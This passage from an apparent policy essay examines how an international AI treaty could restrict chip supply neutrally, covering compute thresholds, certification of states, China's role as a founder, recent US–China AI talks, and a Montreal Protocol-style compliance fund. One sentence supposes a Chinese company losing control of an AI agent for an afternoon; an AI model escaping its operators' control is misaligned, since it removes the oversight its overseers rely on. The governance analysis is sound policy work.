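The United States kept the law but changed how it was applied. It agreed to certify any foreign programme that protected turtles about as well as its own, even if the methods differed, and it opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement before restricting trade.

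The same approach would suit AI. A treaty could require a state to show that nobody is running a prohibited training run on its chips. The state could choose between resident inspectors and tamper-proof monitoring equipment, as long as members could check compliance equally well with either. The treaty could also give every state the same time to adapt, written reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal.

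The shrimp rulings are more useful for drafting restrictions than for litigating over them. WTO rules let a government take any action it considers necessary for its essential security interests, and the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019. When China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security.

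### Neutral in wording or in effect

A capability-neutral criterion for AI might read as follows:

> Members shall not supply AI chips to any state, member or not, that has refused an inspection or where inspectors have found either a training run above the agreed limit or an undeclared chip cluster above the agreed size. Supply shall resume within 30 days after inspectors confirm that the breach has ended.

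An inspector can observe everything here. The words "including a member" stop the founders from exempting themselves. A refused inspection counts as a failure, because otherwise a state with something to hide would keep the inspectors out. The last sentence requires members to resume supply, whereas paragraph 8 of the Montreal Protocol only allows them to.

A criterion can single out particular countries without naming them. Suppose a treaty let a state buy large numbers of chips only if it had already trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP "with a good safety record". Only the countries that lead in AI today could satisfy that clause, even though it would sound like a reward for experience. If a rule restricted states without free elections, everyone would see it as aimed at China. A technical standard can also favor particular countries if it requires a security device that only Nvidia's chips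 contain.

Drafters can expose such clauses by swapping the states' positions and asking, for example, whether American negotiators would still call the clause fair if China had most of the chips and the United States were trying to catch up. They can also apply the draft to every state's actual record before anyone signs. If the allies pass and the rivals fail despite similar conduct, the draft probably contains a hidden criterion. Unequal results alone don't prove bias, since a ban on secret data centres will only catch states that have them.

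### Certifying whole countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, develop the conduct test into a full system. They propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify states rather than companies. To be certified, a state would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. In one version, the regulator would license training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Certified states could refuse to export chips to uncertified states or to import AI-dependent goods from them.

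Civil aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines. The agency cannot ground airlines, but the United States can ban a country's airlines if the country's supervision falls short of the agency's standards. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the same standards. Both countries thus rely on common standards, though each enforces them itself.

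A common standard would not be very neutral if only rich states could afford to meet it. Trager and colleagues would therefore let a small state ask the organisation to inspect its companies, which would cost less than building its own regulator.

They would also make enforcement a condition of certification, to discourage free riding. If a member lost its own certificate by selling to uncertified states, it would find enforcing the rule easier than ignoring it. But the arrangement could collapse quickly, because if one or two large markets left, others might follow.

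Two features of the proposal would worry an outsider. In a footnote, Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, since existing export restrictions also depend on other factors. China might pass every test and still be unable to buy chips, which would remove most of its incentive to pass. The proposal also judges whole countries, a fault the Appellate Body found in the shrimp ban. A hospital with easily monitored chips could lose its supply because of a secret project elsewhere in the country. A treaty could let such sites apply on their own, but only if inspectors could make sure the chips stayed there.

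### The thresholds in the Scher draft

Scher and colleagues also set a threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, but they would ban training above it rather than require a licence. Monitoring would begin at 10²² FLOP. Anyone could keep up to 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, and these would take about a week to reach that level, so a small laboratory could still experiment without asking permission. These limits are the same for every member and, on their face, about as neutral as a criterion can be.

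The unit of measurement also affects whether a limit treats states alike. Article II of the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on superintelligence, measures clusters by computing speed, so a large Nvidia server and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 fall under the same limit. Scher and colleagues add a memory limit, equal to the memory of 16 H100s, to make it harder to spread a prohibited training run over many small clusters. Nvidia's later H200 is no faster than the H100 but has much more memory, so ten H200s would exceed the limit. If one country's chips had far more memory than another's, the same limit would restrict that country at a smaller number of chips.

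The ban would also treat existing models differently from new ones. Between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Their owners could keep running them, but could train them further only up to 10²³ FLOP. A state without such a model could not build one while the ban lasted. This disadvantage would be limited because developers have released many of these models for anyone to download, though the most capable ones often stay private.

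A fixed threshold also becomes less strict over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. Their draft therefore restricts research on algorithms and lets the treaty's technical body revise the limits. One paper that Scholefield and colleagues review recommends revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. The members could abuse such frequent changes by lowering the limit just as a rival was about to start a run. That would be harder if they had to publish the evidence for each change and apply the change to every state on the same day.

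The choice of inspectors is less neutral. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either side could block it. Brazil and China would face the same limit, but only China would have inspectors who could block the other's runs.

### Two states and six rules

Even a uniform rule affects unequal states differently. Suppose State A has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and State B has 100,000. That is close to the ratio between the United States and China, if Parrack's estimate of nine to one is right.

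| Rule | State A | State B | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10:1 | 900,000 |
| Freeze on new capacity | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10:1 | 900,000 |
| Each may grow by 50 percent | 1,500,000 | 150,000 | 10:1 | 1,350,000 |
| Each may add 50,000 | 1,050,000 | 150,000 | 7:1 | 900,000 |
| Common ceiling of 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1:1 | 0 |
| Ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10:1 | 900,000 |

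State A could describe a freeze on compute as equal treatment because neither side may add any, but State B would see it as permanent second place. Equal percentage growth sounds more generous, but if both grow by 50%, State A gains 500,000 H100-equivalents and State B only 50,000, so the gap widens by half. Letting each add the same amount would reduce the ratio of State A's compute to State B's, though very slowly.

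State B would readily call the common ceiling equal because it would give up nothing, but State A would have to give up nine-tenths of its capacity and would surely refuse. The ceiling is worded as neutrally as the freeze, so neutral wording doesn't settle which kind of equality the parties want.

The ban on large training runs binds both states, though it leaves the table unchanged. At about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per H100, State A could put 8.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP into a hundred-day run, and State B a tenth of that. Under the ban, neither may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP in a training run. State B could in principle reach that limit in under three hours and State A in about 17 minutes, so a shortage of chips would no longer hold State B back in training a single model. State A could still carry out ten times as many permitted experiments and run ten times as many AI workers in its companies,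 laboratories and armed forces.

A similar argument helped end the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for limits below existing levels. The treaty limited every signatory's battleships to 35,000 tons each, much as a training ban would limit the size of each run. It also set total battleship tonnage for the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio far more than the limit on each ship. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, demanded the same upper limit for all three navies, and walked out of the next naval conference when the others refused.

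China would probably find the training ban the most acceptable of the rules the United States might also accept. Its best models are close behind American ones, so a ban would stop both countries near the same level, before the American ninefold advantage in computing power could widen the gap. Scher and colleagues say their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". But Beijing could not call the result equal while the United States could run nine times as many AI workers, which would matter greatly to a government worried about military uses.

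Their draft would let the Executive Council limit the world's annual production of AI chips to the replacement of old ones and "modest expansion", but no article divides the permitted chips between countries. If each member received chips in proportion to those it already had, the ten-to-one ratio would remain. Reserving most of the expansion for states with fewer chips would narrow the gap without requiring the United States to destroy any.

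### What neutrality does to enforcement

A neutral rule makes it harder to act on suspicion. With a list of restricted countries, Washington can stop shipments to a country because intelligence officers think smugglers are using it. A conduct test requires evidence that members can show one another, and sharing it may reveal how they got it. The biggest loss is in speed of response, because the evader can keep buying chips while the members argue.

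A neutral rule must also apply to the states that wrote it. If an American company secretly did a training run above the limit, the members would have to stop supplying chips to the United States. They could do this, because Nvidia relies on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence and would be very reluctant to cut it off. Outsiders will notice that the threat is much weaker against the United States than against anyone else. Scher and colleagues mention one possible answer, which is to put switches inside large chip clusters that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's hardware. Each could then enforce the rule against the other without Taiwan's help, although the switches would also be tempting targets in a war.

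The members would gain wider cooperation in return. American export controls depend on the Netherlands and Japan to withhold chip-making equipment, and Carnegie warned that both might refuse further bans if Washington restricted its allies as well. To stop chip smuggling, the countries along the route have to search cargo and prosecute their own companies. They have more reason to do this for a rule that also protects them from arbitrary restriction than for a list that Washington can put them on next year. That should help the coalition cover more of the supply, detect more breaches and last longer.

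No study measures whether these gains outweigh the loss of speed, but for chips they probably do, because a few suppliers and many transit countries have to cooperate. The treaty can also recover much of the speed. In the Scher draft, the head of the technical body may immediately tighten certain limits in an emergency, and the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The same power could cover a temporary halt in deliveries to a suspected violator. Thirty days without new chips would do little harm to an innocent state, but it would not stop a violator from using chips it already had.

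### Compliance on paper

A determined rival could pass a conduct test without changing its plans. It could enact the required laws, welcome inspectors to its known data centres, buy chips as a state in good standing, and carry out prohibited work elsewhere. A list avoids this danger because the rival never gets the chips, however well it appears to behave.

Financial regulation gives some reason for concern that governments could meet a treaty's criteria by passing laws they never use. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, issues 40 recommendations against money laundering. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with them in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but add that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess.

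The Task Force therefore also assesses whether each country achieves eleven practical outcomes. An AI treaty could likewise base access on inspectors' findings rather than on the laws a country has passed. It could also resolve any doubt against the owner of the chips. Under the Scher draft, the owner must switch off a facility's chips if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about how they are being used. A rival that only pretended to comply would have to deceive the inspectors continuously at every monitored site.

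In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that physical inspections could begin immediately, with inspectors counting chips and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed. Checking what the chips are used for is harder, because a cheat could split a large training run among sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. One promising defence is to put chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections to everything else. Each group could then answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently share a large training run. Scher and Thiergart judged that most verification methods still needed years of development.

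The rival could also comply honestly until it had enough chips and then leave. The Scher draft requires a year's notice and the removal or destruction of the departing state's large clusters, but a government that has decided to break out may ignore these requirements. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Delivering chips in stages would limit how many any state could take with it.

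A list of restricted countries does not prevent smuggling or hidden projects either. Smugglers have supplied China with chips through countries that faced few restrictions, and a friendly government can also hide a dangerous project. If inspectors can't tell what a Chinese data centre is doing, the same is true of a similar American one, so a neutral rule would halt new chip deliveries to both until inspectors had better tools. American companies would miss out on far more chips than Chinese companies would.

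## Making China a founding member

Outsiders will ask who wrote a criterion, even one that treats every state alike. If the United States and its allies write it and then invite China to accept it, China has to check the wording for hidden disadvantages. If Chinese negotiators had helped choose the wording, they would already know what it meant.

### What a founder gets

A founding member negotiates the original text and is bound by it from the start. A state that joins later usually has to accept the existing text, and may have to make further concessions to get in. China negotiated for fifteen years to join the World Trade Organization. When it joined in 2001, it accepted terms that no founder faced, including a clause that, for twelve years, let other members restrict surges of Chinese goods under looser rules than usual.

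Founders also set the treaty's numerical limits. Scher and colleagues call many of the figures in their draft treaty a "best guess" and expect negotiators to revise them. A founder could argue for a training limit of 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁴. A state that joined later would have to persuade the existing members to change a limit they had already agreed on.

Many founders reserve seats for themselves, often with a veto. The main victors of the Second World War designed the United Nations Security Council and kept its five permanent seats. A Chinese veto on the Scher draft's Executive Council would ease one of China's main worries, that the other members would wait until China depended on their chips and then vote to cut it off. The veto would protect China much less against a broken promise, because it could not force Nvidia to deliver chips.

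### China's record with arms treaties

China had no part in negotiating the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The government in Beijing did not yet hold China's seat at the United Nations, and the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the text together. When the treaty opened for signature in 1968, Beijing denounced it as a fraud by two superpowers that wanted to keep their nuclear monopoly. China stayed out for 24 years. When it joined in March 1992, it urged the nuclear powers to promise never to use nuclear weapons first and to bring home the ones they kept abroad. The treaty requires neither, and by then China had little chance of adding them.

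By contrast, Chinese diplomats took part in the Geneva talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1980, and China signed the convention on 13 January 1993, the day it opened for signature. China ratified it four days before it took effect in 1997. The convention obliges members to destroy chemical weapons they have abandoned on another member's territory. China wanted this rule because Japan had left large numbers of them in China during the Second World War. Japan is still destroying them, long after the original deadline.

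China still had complaints. In its statement on signing, it warned other members not to abuse surprise inspections and called for abolishing all export controls inconsistent with the convention. A Chinese delegation negotiating an AI treaty would probably make the same demand about American chip controls.

| Treaty | Opened | China's part in the drafting | When China joined | What Beijing said about the text |
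|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | None | 1992 | First called it a superpower fraud, later asked for no-first-use pledges |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | None | 1984 | Criticised the lack of verification and of an explicit ban on use |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Took part from 1980 | Signed 1993, ratified 1997 | Welcomed it, but warned against abuse of inspections |
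| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | Took part throughout | Signed 1996, has not ratified | Supported it, but opposed the use of espionage in verification |

China signed the two treaties it helped to write as soon as they opened, and took 12 and 24 years to join the other two. But four treaties are a small sample, and China changed a great deal between them. In 1968 it was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution and hostile to most international bodies. By 1992 it wanted to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square, and France, the other nuclear power outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had announced that it would join. China also joined the Montreal Protocol, which others had written, in 1991, after they improved its terms for developing countries. An early signature may not lead to much either, since neither China nor the United States has ratified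 the test ban treaty.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's drafters left a place for China. They defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and China had done so in 1964. When China joined 24 years late, it therefore had the same rank as the drafters, including a veto over amendments. An AI treaty that had to start without China could similarly reserve a council seat for it. China would still have to accept a text that others had written, but it would not have to accept a lower rank.

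### China first or allies first

Scher and colleagues would begin with the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. China therefore has to take part from the beginning, and other countries have to join before that competitor catches up. They expect a coalition led by both powers to attract nearly everyone else. Their proposed council is small so that it can change the rules quickly, but it could admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI.

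*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a framework that starts with the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their most advanced AI systems, share the benefits with poorer members, and stop non-members from undercutting these commitments, partly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing. The allies would go first because they have the leverage. They were already coordinating their export controls and, according to O'Keefe, account for more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. He would open membership to most states that accept the whole package, but leaves undecided whether that includes non-democracies.

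The order in which countries join differs between the plans, partly because the plans require different sacrifices. O'Keefe's members would go on developing AI under common safety standards, so they could hope to stay ahead of China if it had not joined. Members of the Scher treaty would stop developing AI. The allies would lose their lead within months if they did this without China, by the draft's estimate, so that treaty cannot begin with the allies alone.

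The two plans also restrict very different states at first. If the allies start the treaty without China, the main outsider is China, which has the least trust in the members and the best chance of managing without them. If China helps to found the treaty, the outsiders are mostly countries that cannot make advanced chips and have no leading AI projects to give up. The same restrictions on non-parties would put far more pressure on these countries than on China.

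O'Keefe concedes that if China builds an independent chip industry, his framework will be "seriously weakened" unless it admits China. He wrote that in July 2024, before DeepSeek-R1 and the prototype lithography machine in Shenzhen, and the case for waiting to admit China has become weaker since then.

His choice of precedent would not help in Beijing either. He suggests that the framework could at first look like a modern version of COCOM, the committee through which Western governments kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. COCOM also restricted China, and for several years in the 1950s its rules were stricter for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain stopped applying the stricter rules in 1957 because it wanted the trade. A Chinese official could cite this history as strong evidence that an allied chip club was containment, and a member of the club might notice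 that Britain had put trade ahead of the stricter rules.

Still, the allies could start immediately, without China's agreement. The chemical weapons talks took more than a decade, and China might drag out talks on AI while its factories improved. The allies' readiness to go ahead alone would also give China a reason to settle. The allies could agree among themselves on what to offer and what to withhold, then negotiate the treaty with China before fixing any of its text. That would keep most of O'Keefe's leverage.

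If the treaty started with only the United States and China, they would still depend on the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan to carry out the restrictions. Those governments would give up export sales under rules they had not written, and Japan and Taiwan would be very uneasy about obeying a council that included China but not them.

### What China has founded and what it has agreed with Washington

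No treaty of either kind is under negotiation. China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. The 37 members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa and Iran, but not India, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates.

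SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) outlines the founding agreement. A Council makes decisions, a Secretariat carries them out, and the Council may admit non-members as observers. The organisation is supposed to be open to any state. Its priorities are to train people and spread AI services in developing countries, to match AI suppliers with users, and to support the work of the United Nations. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists common technical standards and support for open-source software as priorities.

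Nothing in this list requires a member to limit training runs, declare its chips or admit inspectors, so a government could carry out all of it without slowing its AI programme. WAICO therefore does not replace the kind of treaty that Scher and colleagues want, and a country could join both. It does show that China wants to write rules for AI as well as sign them. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said that China presents itself as "speaking up for developing countries". That role would make a private deal with Washington awkward for China to explain.

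Talks with Washington have moved in small steps. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. In September, just before their second summit of the year, Trump said that both countries opposed new guardrails. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, referring to the US Department of Justice, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (Naharnet, 2026).

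The September summit in Washington nevertheless produced the hotline for AI incidents, which both governments confirmed, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. But in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, nobody outside the two governments could say whether China would alert the United States if a Chinese company lost control of an AI agent for an afternoon.

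The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and reportedly agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but the evidence for this is thin. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) takes the phrase from an NBC interview in which Trump said "we didn't get into the definition". In Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language account from China's state news agency, Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate more closely, prevent risks from AI and keep it under human control, but this does not confirm that they agreed on guardrails.

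A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), supports a narrower claim. In it, Treasury Secretary Bessent says both sides agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how this will work. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the summit, Bessent also said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

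None of this limits anyone's training runs or chips. Scher and colleagues propose building up to their treaty in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency, and a working hotline would fit the first stage well. But the two sides are still far from writing a treaty together. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

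### What enforcement gains and loses

China's entry would add little to the members' current output of chips, because Huawei's production is still tiny compared with that of its American competitors. Most of the gain in coverage would come later. China is the outsider most likely to build a complete chip supply chain of its own, and outside the treaty it could then sell to every state that the members restricted. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne, though an American official defending chip controls would be inclined to think so. He also said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may still buy, because it was trying to develop its own.

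Under the formula for joining, China's membership could help bring in third countries that Washington could not persuade alone. An imaginary Gulf state might value full access to the members' chips at 100, trust the members at 0.6, and stand to lose 30 by complying and giving up its own programme. If it could get 40 percent of that value outside the treaty, largely from China, joining would gain it only 20 in access, and it would stay out. With China inside the treaty and only 10 percent available elsewhere, the gain would be 50, and it would join.

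Detection should also improve. Smugglers have a large market in China, where the authorities now have little reason to look for chips that only American law forbids. As a founder, China would have to declare its chips, admit inspectors and treat a hidden cluster as a breach of its own obligations. Chinese police could find a warehouse full of chips in Shenzhen much more easily than American intelligence could.

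As a founding member, China would probably bargain for weaker inspections. In the test-ban talks it wanted to make on-site inspections hard to order, and the final treaty requires 30 of the executive council's 51 members to approve one. In the chemical weapons talks, China and other countries sought tighter limits on surprise inspections, and by 1991 the United States had retreated from its earlier demand for inspections anywhere at short notice. A treaty written only by allies might contain stricter inspections, but they would reveal nothing about China's data centres if China refused to sign.

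A founder also learns how the monitoring works. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, carried out secret nuclear work in the 1980s at Tuwaitha, where international inspectors regularly visited declared reactors. It knew which buildings they would ask to see. A Chinese or American official who had helped design the AI inspections would know which sensors monitored a data centre and how long analysts took to investigate an odd reading. Both governments might be tempted to use that knowledge to cheat. Scher and colleagues therefore let each power keep monitoring the other independently, using satellites, intercepted signals and other national intelligence, without having to disclose all its methods to the council.

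The greatest danger is the veto, because a two-member council that needs both votes cannot act against either member and might not act against their friends. China has both supported and blocked sanctions on North Korea. From 2006 to 2017, it voted for every round of Security Council sanctions on North Korea's weapons programme, but in 2022 it joined Russia in vetoing another round. In 2024, Russia used its veto to end the mandate of the experts who monitored the sanctions, while China abstained. On an AI council, China might protect Pakistan, and the United States might protect Israel.

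The council would not have to vote on every breach. Under the model criterion for an AI treaty, deliveries stop once inspectors find a violation, and a founder could not veto an automatic stop. It could still pressure the inspectors or dispute their findings. With automatic stops, enforcement would probably be stronger if China were a member, because inspectors could then work in the country where violations matter most after the United States.

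### How a two-power council would look to everyone else

A council of only the United States and China would leave most other countries in roughly the position China is in now. Article I of the Scher draft allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. It excludes non-members "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". The Indian or Brazilian government might accept that reason and still resent the two states for appointing themselves to apply it.

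Strictly speaking, this would not be containment, because the founders would accept the same training limits and any state could end the restriction by joining. But India would still have a lower rank than the founders after it joined. Chinese inspectors could block an Indian laboratory's training run, even though Chinese and Indian soldiers fought a deadly border clash in 2020.

India has refused this sort of bargain before. It never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory, and it built nuclear weapons. It later saw China use its seat in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export control club that decides by consensus, to keep it out. Brazil joined the treaty only in 1998, after setting up a joint inspection agency with Argentina. The Gulf states have money and energy for data centres, and they gain from dealing with both Washington and Beijing. A joint council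 would take that advantage away, and a payment would hardly make up for it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty attracted 191 parties despite setting different rules for nuclear and non-nuclear states, which suggests that most states will accept inequality. But the few that stayed out or left include four that built nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence from appearing anywhere even once, so four such holdouts would be a disaster by their standard.

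China might object to a two-seat council. At WAICO's launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that "a handful of countries" could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China would have trouble justifying a council of two to its 36 partners after that.

One remedy is a larger founding group, perhaps including the main chip suppliers, India, Brazil and a Gulf state. O'Keefe would have developing countries help shape the whole package from the beginning, since they know best which benefits would persuade them to join. The founders could also let other states join as founders until a fixed date. China did this with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, offering founder status to states that applied by the end of March 2015. Britain applied that month against American wishes, other American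 allies followed, and the bank began with 57 prospective founders. China still kept enough votes to block major decisions.

Rotating seats would require the two powers to give up less, but would be much less valuable to everyone else. If 100 states shared four seats with two-year terms, each would serve one term every fifty years. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better arrangement. Its executive council has 41 seats divided among regions, and each region reserves some for the states with the largest chemical industries. An AI treaty could reserve seats for states with large chip industries or many data centres. India could then expect to serve often without being named in the treaty.

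A larger group would take longer to agree, and Scher and colleagues warn that delay lets more chips spread and makes them harder to track. The United States and China could deal with this by accepting provisional limits on their own training runs while the larger group wrote the rules for non-members. These limits would not deny anyone chips, so India and Brazil would have no reason to call them containment. If the next competitor really is a couple of years behind, the negotiators would have about that long to finish.

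## Paying for compliance through a shared fund

A government that helped to write an AI treaty may still struggle to afford compliance. It would have to find the chips on its territory, put them where inspectors could watch them, and hire people to run the system. The same difficulty arose early in the Montreal Protocol. According to *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change*, developing countries hesitated to ratify because they worried about the cost of complying and the effect on their development. The parties responded by creating the Multilateral Fund at a meeting in London in June 1990.

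China and India helped estimate the costs of compliance before they joined the protocol. A working-group record from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the protocol's parties, lists them with Brazil and Egypt as preparing studies of their extra costs before the London meeting. The parties then agreed on $160 million for the fund's first three years, with up to $80 million more if further countries joined, which everyone took to mean China and India. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

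### How the Multilateral Fund works

A developing country qualified for money from the fund if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the CFCs and halons on the protocol's original list, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* page. It also got ten extra years to comply. All other members have to pay into the fund, in shares that follow the UN's scale of assessments, which is based mainly on national income. Under the terms on the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* page, this money has to be in addition to existing aid.

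The Fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of complying. An incremental cost is what a factory spends because of the treaty beyond what it would have spent anyway. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* tells assessors to choose the most cost-effective option, look for other uses for the old plant, and consider how to avoid deindustrialisation and lost exports. The Ozone Secretariat's text of the London decision also requires them to avoid counting any cost twice and to allow for savings.

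A hypothetical refrigerator factory uses 100 tonnes of CFCs a year. Converting it requires $900,000 for new equipment, $100,000 for training and testing, and $300,000 for more expensive chemicals during the changeover. The new process saves $100,000 elsewhere, so the incremental cost is $1.2 million. The Fund does not pay for the share of a factory that a multinational from a rich country owns. If that share is a quarter, the grant falls to $900,000, or $9 for each kilogram of CFCs the factory stops using. In the 1990s the Fund's Executive Committee set a ceiling of $13.76 a kilogram for domestic refrigerators, so this project would be under the limit.

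To get the money, a government writes a proposal with the World Bank or one of three UN agencies. The Executive Committee, half of whose members come from developing countries, decides whether to approve the proposal. The agency then spends the money with the government's consent. At first the committee mostly paid for one factory at a time. Desai and Mathur argued in *Market-based instruments for the implementation of the Montreal Protocol in developing countries* that countries also needed enforceable limits on each firm's use of the chemicals. Without such limits, one factory could take a grant and convert while another bought more CFCs. The committee later moved to agreements covering several years and whole industries or countries. Under these agreements, the committee releases each instalment after independent verifiers confirm that the country stayed within its limit, and cuts the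 funding if the country exceeded it.

The protocol also ties the developing countries' duties to the rich countries' payments. An early draft in the Ozone Secretariat's records let negotiators choose whether those duties would "be subject to" the funding or "depend upon" it. They chose "depend upon", which sounds a little less like a legal condition. Even so, a developing country can notify the secretariat that it cannot comply because the money or technology fell short, and nobody may then use the non-compliance procedure against it until the next meeting of the parties has considered the matter.

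The Multilateral Fund lists a budget of $160 million for 1991–1993, between $450 million and $573 million for each three-year period from 1994 to 2023, and $965 million for 2024–2026. These budgets total about $6.2 billion, but actual spending is lower because a budget can include unspent money from the previous one.

In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million for 2027–2029. The Ozone Secretariat reports that only $360 million of that is new and the other $335 million is carried over. The protocol's expert panel had put the need at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the parties agreed on 57 percent of its lowest estimate. The secretariat calls the support adequate, and the large carry-over suggests that projects had been spending slowly. But a government that had planned around the panel's figures would now have to revise its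 plans.

### Whether the money secured compliance

The protocol has largely succeeded. Its members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. They are now reducing HFCs, replacement chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and almost all of them have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). But trade bans and good substitutes also helped, so the Fund accounts for only part of this success.

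CFC-11, a chemical once used to make insulating foam, is a harder test. In 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. A second team traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The Fund had agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories, and China had shut the declared ones by 2007. But some foam makers bought CFC-11 from illegal producers because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China cracked down after the discovery, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen roughly to their level before the rise.

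The grants had closed the known factories, but they did not make hidden ones less profitable. The incentive to open another factory also outlasts a grant for closing one. Scientists found evidence of cheating by measuring the air at remote stations. A hidden AI cluster releases no chemical that such stations could detect, so an AI fund would have to pay for detection as well as compliance.

Even air samples don't always settle the matter. Another gas, HFC-23, is a by-product of making a common refrigerant, and scientists find more of it in the atmosphere than countries' reports account for. Delegates at the November 2026 meeting encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

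### What compliance would cost under an AI treaty

The Multilateral Fund's method would suit several costs of an AI treaty. Moving scattered chips into one monitored building, cameras, seals and inspectors' visits can all be priced. The cost of securing a data centre is a little harder to assess, since locks and guards also protect the owner's business secrets. An AI treaty's fund could deduct something for that benefit, just as the Multilateral Fund deducts savings.

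Negotiators could even put a price on slower chips. Suppose that monitoring equipment reduces the output of a data centre with 1,000 H100s by 5 percent. Another 50 chips would make up the loss. Scher and colleagues give a price of $500,000 for 16 chips, or $31,250 each, so the extra chips would cost about $1.6 million. Any dispute between the two sides could then focus on the 5 percent estimate.

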